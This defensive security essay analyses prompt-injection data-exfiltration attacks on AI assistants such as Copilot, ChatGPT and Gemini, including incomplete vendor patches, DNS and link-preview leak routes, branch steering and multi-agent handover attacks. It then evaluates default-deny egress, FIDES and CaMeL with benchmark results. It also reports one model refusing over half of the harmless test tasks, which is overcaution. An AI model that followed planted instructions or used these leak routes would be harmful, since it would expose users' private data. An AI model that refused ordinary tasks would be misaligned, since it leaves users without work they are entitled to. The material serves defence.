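Incomplete patches are an old problem. Google's Project Zero team, which looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, has tracked zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists. Some of these are variants of flaws the vendor had already dealt with.

Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, found that 25% of the zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to flaws already public. Stone (2022) reported that at least nine of the 18 zero-days in the first half of 2022 were variants of patched flaws, and that better patching and testing could have prevented them. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) counted 17 variants among the 41 zero-days in all of 2022, or 41%. Eight of the 41 were variants of flaws that attackers had exploited in 2020 or 2021.

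The failures Stone describes resemble those seen in Copilot. For one flaw in Windows and another in Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, the vendor blocked the path used in the demonstrated attack but left the underlying error, so attackers reached it by a different path. Apple fixed an error in iOS by checking whether a size was too large, but not whether it was too small. A flaw in WebKit, the engine of Apple's browser, was fixed in 2013, reintroduced in 2016, and exploited in a real attack in 2022.

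Google calls a patch complete only if it is correct, meaning attackers can no longer exploit the flaw at all, and comprehensive, meaning the vendor has applied the fix everywhere it is needed. The first Word mitigation wasn't correct, because other instructions still worked. The url_safe fix wasn't comprehensive, because the macOS app lacked it. The response to EchoLeak probably wasn't comprehensive either, because it left a Bing service able to do what the Teams service had done.

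The shares can't be compared. Google counts how many of the flaws that attackers have used were variants. The record for assistants starts from bypasses, so nearly every entry is a variant by selection, and attackers are known to have used almost none of them. These numbers therefore don't show that Microsoft and OpenAI patch their assistants worse than software companies patch browsers.

Google is also cautious about its own totals. A fall in detected zero-days can mean that exploits have become harder to build, that attackers are succeeding with phishing, or that nobody is catching the exploits. Better detection and careless patching both raise the count. The count also depends on who does it. Google's first figure for 2021 was 69. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) reports a later count, by Google's threat analysts and its security firm Mandiant,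 of 106 for 2021 and 97 for 2023.

Stone, of Project Zero, urges vendors to share a planned fix with the person who reported the flaw, who can check whether it addresses the root cause. Had Microsoft let Måløy test each Word mitigation before release, it could have learned then that both could be bypassed. Vendors have tended to tell reporters little about their fixes. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak before it told Radware, and Microsoft never explained to Rehberger how it had stopped his hidden-text links.

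Cloud assistants have one advantage over phones and browsers, which is that the vendor can usually fix them for everybody at once. According to Google, a researcher reported a flaw in a graphics chip used in Android phones in July 2022. The chip's designer, ARM, released a fix in October, and attackers were using the flaw in November, but Android didn't include the fix until April 2023. By contrast, Copilot users got the fix for EchoLeak without installing anything. Apps such as ChatGPT for macOS are the exception, since part of the protection ships with the app.

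The closest parallel is what happened to browsers. Detected zero-days in browsers fell from 26 in 2021 to 15 in 2022. Google credits new defences in Chrome, Safari and Firefox that made whole classes of flaw harder to exploit. It also thinks those defences helped push attackers towards other parts of the phone, such as the code that handles incoming messages, where an attack needs no click and is harder to detect. Browsers probably did become safer, and some of the risk moved to software that people had thought about less. Something similar has happened to ChatGPT's users since OpenAI tightened its check on links. Check Point Research found that they were exposed through name lookups in ChatGPT's code container.

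## Controls that close a whole class of routes

DNS lookups got data out of ChatGPT's code container because OpenAI's link check did not cover them. Rewording the attack got past Microsoft's first Word mitigation, evidently because the fix depended on the wording. To keep working against new variants, a control must cover every route out, and its decisions must not depend on the attacker's wording.

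Ordinary code can close a whole class of routes by blocking outgoing requests by default, switching off risky tools once an assistant has read outside text, or tracking each piece of data and checking where it is going. All three take some features away from the user.

### Refusing outgoing requests by default

Security engineers call outgoing traffic egress. Under default-deny egress, the network refuses every request to a destination that nobody has listed. For an assistant it would work like this:

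1. The vendor runs the model's tools, including any code the model writes, on machines whose only route to the internet is a gateway.
2. The gateway refuses every connection and name lookup unless the destination is on an allowlist.
3. The chat page loads nothing from unlisted sites, because the user's browser is a second route out.
4. A refused request fails, or waits for the user to approve it.

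The gateway inspects only requests, so rewording the planted text doesn't help the attacker. Lan and colleagues found controls such as domain allowlists considerably more effective than defences written into the prompt. Refusing name lookups would have closed the channel that Check Point used, and blocking external resources on the chat page would have stopped Copilot's font leak. Attackers could still use link previews, because Slack or Telegram fetches the page from its own servers. To close that route, the vendor would have to treat posting a message as an outgoing request.

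Default-deny severely limits a general assistant. Deep Research can't do its job if it may open only listed sites, so a vendor that wants to keep both the feature and the allowlist will widen the list. Broad entries made it possible to send data out through Azure storage and Bing. Default-deny suits an agent with a narrow job much better. An agent that files invoices may need only two or three addresses, and someone can check what each of them does with the data it receives. Rehberger recommends this approach on Embrace The Red, where he advises working out the worst an agent could do and then allowlisting its features, since the software that runs the agent can enforce such a list.

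### Keeping untrusted content, private data and a way out apart

An assistant can't leak data in a session that lacks one part of the lethal trifecta (access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out). The simplest way to guarantee this is for the software to start each session with all the tools available, then switch off every tool that can send data or change anything once the assistant reads text that an outsider could have written. Those tools stay off until the user starts a new session.

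Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft measured how much a rule like this hinders an assistant. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), they ran GPT-4o on the harmless tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work. They compared an unprotected assistant, the same assistant with the rule, and FIDES, their own system for tracking data. Their version of the rule had some exceptions, such as for tools that couldn't pass private data to anyone new.

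| Type of task | No defence | Tools restricted after untrusted text | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The unprotected assistant completed about 84% of tasks and the restricted one about 42%, as unweighted averages across the four groups. The travel group avoided this drop because many of its tools fell under the exceptions.

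Separation is especially hard to apply to email, because one message from a stranger stops the assistant from sending anything for the rest of the session. A user who wants to forward a summary would have to copy it by hand.

The restriction also has to persist across sessions. A document, a calendar entry or a saved memory can carry planted text into a session that starts without the restriction, as Radware showed by planting instructions in ChatGPT's memory. The software therefore has to store the "untrusted" mark with each item, which is a step towards tracking data.

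### Tracking where data came from

Data tracking restricts individual actions instead of the whole session. It builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, one model plans the work and uses the tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes to a second, quarantined model that has no tools.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, is the best-known version:

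1. The planning model sees the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes a short program for the whole task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It keeps the results of each tool in variables that the planning model can't read.
3. When the program needs a piece of text understood, the interpreter hands it to the quarantined model and records which data the answer came from.
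4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks those records against a security policy, and refuses the action if the policy forbids it.

Planted text therefore reaches the assistant too late to add a step. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, meaning that trusted information alone determines the set of possible actions. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of the plan the agent follows.

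FIDES plans one action at a time. Its planning model sees trusted results directly, but FIDES replaces untrusted ones with variable names. If the planning model needs information from the hidden text, it can query the quarantined model for an answer in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer gives the attacker at most one bit of influence over what happens next.

Each item in FIDES has an integrity label, which records whether an outsider could have written it, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. When items are combined, the result counts as untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read every item may read the result. For example, if Alice, Ben and Carol may read one email and Ben, Carol and David may read another, only Ben and Carol may read a text made from both.

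### A mailbox summary under a point fix and under data tracking

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise her last three emails and send the summary to her manager. The third email is from a stranger and contains hidden instructions to find a login code elsewhere in the mailbox and pass it to the stranger.

The vendor's point fix removes outside images from the assistant's answers:

1. The model reads the three emails alongside the user's request.
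2. It follows the hidden text, searches the mailbox and finds the code.
3. It writes an image address containing the code, and the filter deletes the image.
4. The stranger tries again with an email that asks for the code by message instead. The filter checks only images, so the code gets out.

The same request under FIDES goes differently:

1. The planning model asks for the three emails. The software stores their text as untrusted variables and shows the model only the names.
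2. The planning model has the quarantined model write a summary. The quarantined model reads the hidden text but can't search the mailbox.
3. The planning model calls the email tool with the manager's address, which the user supplied, and the variable that holds the summary.
4. The software checks that the decision to send and the recipient both came from trusted text, and sends the summary.

The stranger's second email fails in the same way as the first, because nothing in it can become a tool call.

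Even in this small example, a strict policy on confidentiality labels would refuse the user's own request. The manager probably didn't receive all three emails, so she isn't a permitted reader of a summary made from them. Costa and colleagues note that a vendor can waive this check when the decision to send rests only on trusted text, on the assumption that the user meant it. That is reasonable here, but it relies on the user knowing what is in their own mail.

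The stranger can still affect the summary. The quarantined model might follow the hidden text and write an empty or false summary, which the assistant would send to the manager as the user asked. No check on outgoing requests would catch this, or the altered figures in Måløy's Word attack. FIDES could require the message itself to be trusted, but then it would block every summary of an outsider's email.

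Data can also leak if the assistant shows the summary in the chat. By default, FIDES checks its policies before tool calls and treats answers to the user as harmless, but answers were the main route for leaking data from both ChatGPT and Copilot. The quarantined model could put an image address containing text from the other two emails into the summary, and the browser would send that text if the chat page loaded the image. Costa and colleagues say that developers can move the check to cover answers too. A vendor whose chat page loads outside images would have to make that change.

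### What the tests found

After checking the cases by hand, the researchers counted 152 successful AgentDojo attacks against the unprotected assistant and none against FIDES with its policies on. With the policies off, 21 attacks succeeded, because the planning model could reveal the hidden text to itself.

The count of zero successful attacks needs some qualification. The researchers labeled as untrusted every field that at least one AgentDojo attack uses. A vendor has no such list and has to guess which fields attackers will use. AgentDojo also scored three attacks on FIDES as successful, but the researchers discounted them. One of their grounds for discounting an attack was that their policy allowed the action, such as sending a Slack message without a link. That action might still be what the attacker wanted.

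Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary assistant held to the same policies, but about 34 points fewer than an assistant with no defence. A secure system probably should refuse some of the lost tasks. Many of the banking tasks, for example, ask the assistant to read a file and do what it says, which software can't distinguish from obeying an injection. Other failures were the model's own mistakes, such as mixing up variable names. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, did better, raising the completion rate for travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

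The newest figures for CaMeL come from a harder setting, in which Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents, with one agent assigning the work. They gave each agent its own CaMeL, then tested their extension, multi-CaMeL, which also controls the messages between agents.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | multi-CaMeL | Attacks that worked without CaMeL |
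|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% |

Running CaMeL in each agent cut the attack success rate to 0.5% or less for every model. With multi-CaMeL, none of the 949 attempts per model succeeded. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised that it was being tested on injection. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version.

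*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. For GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in this test, CaMeL roughly halved the number of tasks completed, though the drop may be smaller for a single agent than for a team. The drop is also smaller for newer models, probably because they write better plans. The plan has to be complete before the program reads any data, so the assistant can't add a step if it later finds it needs one. In a separate test on industrial maintenance tasks, some agents couldn't find the requested data and returned data for a nearby date or machine instead, and the program continued with that data.

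GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so in this test adding CaMeL lowered its score by 13 points without preventing any attacks. CaMeL may still be useful for strong models, because the attacks were fixed in advance and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 might not resist an attacker who adapts. CaMeL's guarantee is meant to hold against such an attacker, but this test doesn't measure whether it does. The researchers also ran CaMeL without policies on where data may go, so the results provide little evidence about leaks in which the attacker corrupts the data without changing the plan.

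### Where the guarantees stop

FIDES guarantees that private data doesn't flow directly to someone who shouldn't have it. It doesn't cover what an observer can infer from which tools the assistant uses, their order, or their timing. Closing those channels would mean blocking nearly every visible action after the assistant has read anything private. ZombieAgent leaks data this way, through which of a fixed set of links the assistant opens. FIDES would make this harder, since the planted text couldn't directly tell the assistant to make the requests.

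CaMeL has a similar gap, known as branch steering, in which untrusted data selects among the branches already in the plan. The gap widens as plans become more complex. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. In those plans, a language model decided the direction of about 24 branches, compared with about two in AgentDojo plans. An attacker who could set all 24 independently could choose among about 17 million paths, instead of about four. Real plans allow far fewer, because one branch often rules out another.

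The quarantined model can also mislead an agent that never leaves its plan. *Secure-CUA* (2026) describes an attack in which the plan is to click a particular button, which the quarantined model has to find on the screen. The attacker plants text on the page to try to make that model point at a different button. The program stays the same, and so would the record of what the agent decided to do.

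Agents that are each secure on their own may be insecure when they work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave one agent a database of job applicants and another the power to send messages, and a third agent directed both. All three ran CaMeL. The user asked for a summary to be sent to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The directing agent pasted the summary, with the instruction still in it, into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the request as coming from its user and planned the extra email. Tenable had exploited much the same handover between SearchGPT and ChatGPT. Multi-CaMeL prevents this attack by passing data between agents separately from instructions, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

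Both systems treat what the user types as trusted. Reprompt and SearchLeak put the attacker's words into a link, and Copilot received them as the user's message, so a tracking system would have labelled them trusted. The vendor has to label such text by how it arrived, as OpenAI did when it started checking whether a question came through another website's link.

The software that enforces these controls can also have bugs. CaMeL's interpreter sometimes leaves a variable marked as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined its value, and multi-CaMeL inherits the bug.

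### Approval prompts and loose policies

When a policy blocks an action the user wants, the system usually asks the user to approve it. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead to confirmation fatigue, and OpenAI worries about the same effect with warnings on links. In Anthropic's study, developers approved most of the dangerous commands, which suggests that both are right. Confirmation requests are most useful when they are rare, which requires a policy that permits nearly all legitimate actions.

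That pressure leads vendors to loosen their policies. Copilot's lists of permitted sites grew until they included test systems and a Bing service that fetched any address. Data tracking can be loosened in the same way through its labels. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted after a detector finds no injection in it. They add that relying on detectors can weaken the guarantee. An attacker who fooled the detector would get the document treated as the user's own words. Confidentiality labels can also be wrong from the start, because software may infer an email's readers from its address line and miss anyone it was forwarded to.

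Data tracking also adds cost because it needs a capable planning model. In a pilot in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), small local models often wrote programs that failed to run, though the pilot's 20 tasks were too few to rank the models. The paper suggests using a strong model for the plan and a cheaper one for reading the screen.

### What vendors had adopted by late 2026

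OpenAI's public-index check and its optional Lockdown Mode are both controls in ordinary code, and Lockdown Mode comes closer to default-deny. Anthropic also uses ordinary code to limit which addresses Claude may open. Willison called this limit impressive when he reported how Ayush Paul got around it.

Google doesn't let Gemini display images from outside addresses, so the company considers Gemini immune to EchoLeak's automatic image leak. This control closes the whole class of image leaks, because neither the wording of the attack nor the image's destination matters. For links, Google checks addresses with Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous sites. This is a weaker control, since a site the attacker set up yesterday may have no bad reputation yet. The Next Web points out that SearchLeak's malicious link led to Microsoft's own site and would have passed any filter based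 on reputation. According to Embrace The Red, Google also uses its search index, as OpenAI does, to limit which addresses Gemini may display or open without asking.

In 2025, Tenable found that Gemini rerouted links through a google.com address and cut off suspicious answers, so Tenable looked for a way to send data out through Gemini's tools. It found one in the browsing tool. Google's filters worked on Gemini's answers, but the browsing tool made its own requests.

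Microsoft's approach is harder to assess. Its 2025 account of its defences lists user consent and the "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods". Blocking known methods is closer to a set of point fixes than to a class-level control, although Microsoft says it looks for variants. The account mentions research into new design patterns separately from its other defences. Microsoft's researchers developed FIDES, but neither Microsoft nor Google appears to have announced that its main assistant runs on FIDES or CaMeL.

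In May 2026, Rehberger doubted that Copilot used anything like these public-URL checks, and his doubt still seems justified. SearchLeak, which Varonis published the following month, sent an email's title inside a Bing URL that no crawler could have recorded, so a public-index check would have blocked it. Microsoft doesn't appear to have announced such a check since then, but it also hasn't explained how it fixed SearchLeak, so it may have added one.
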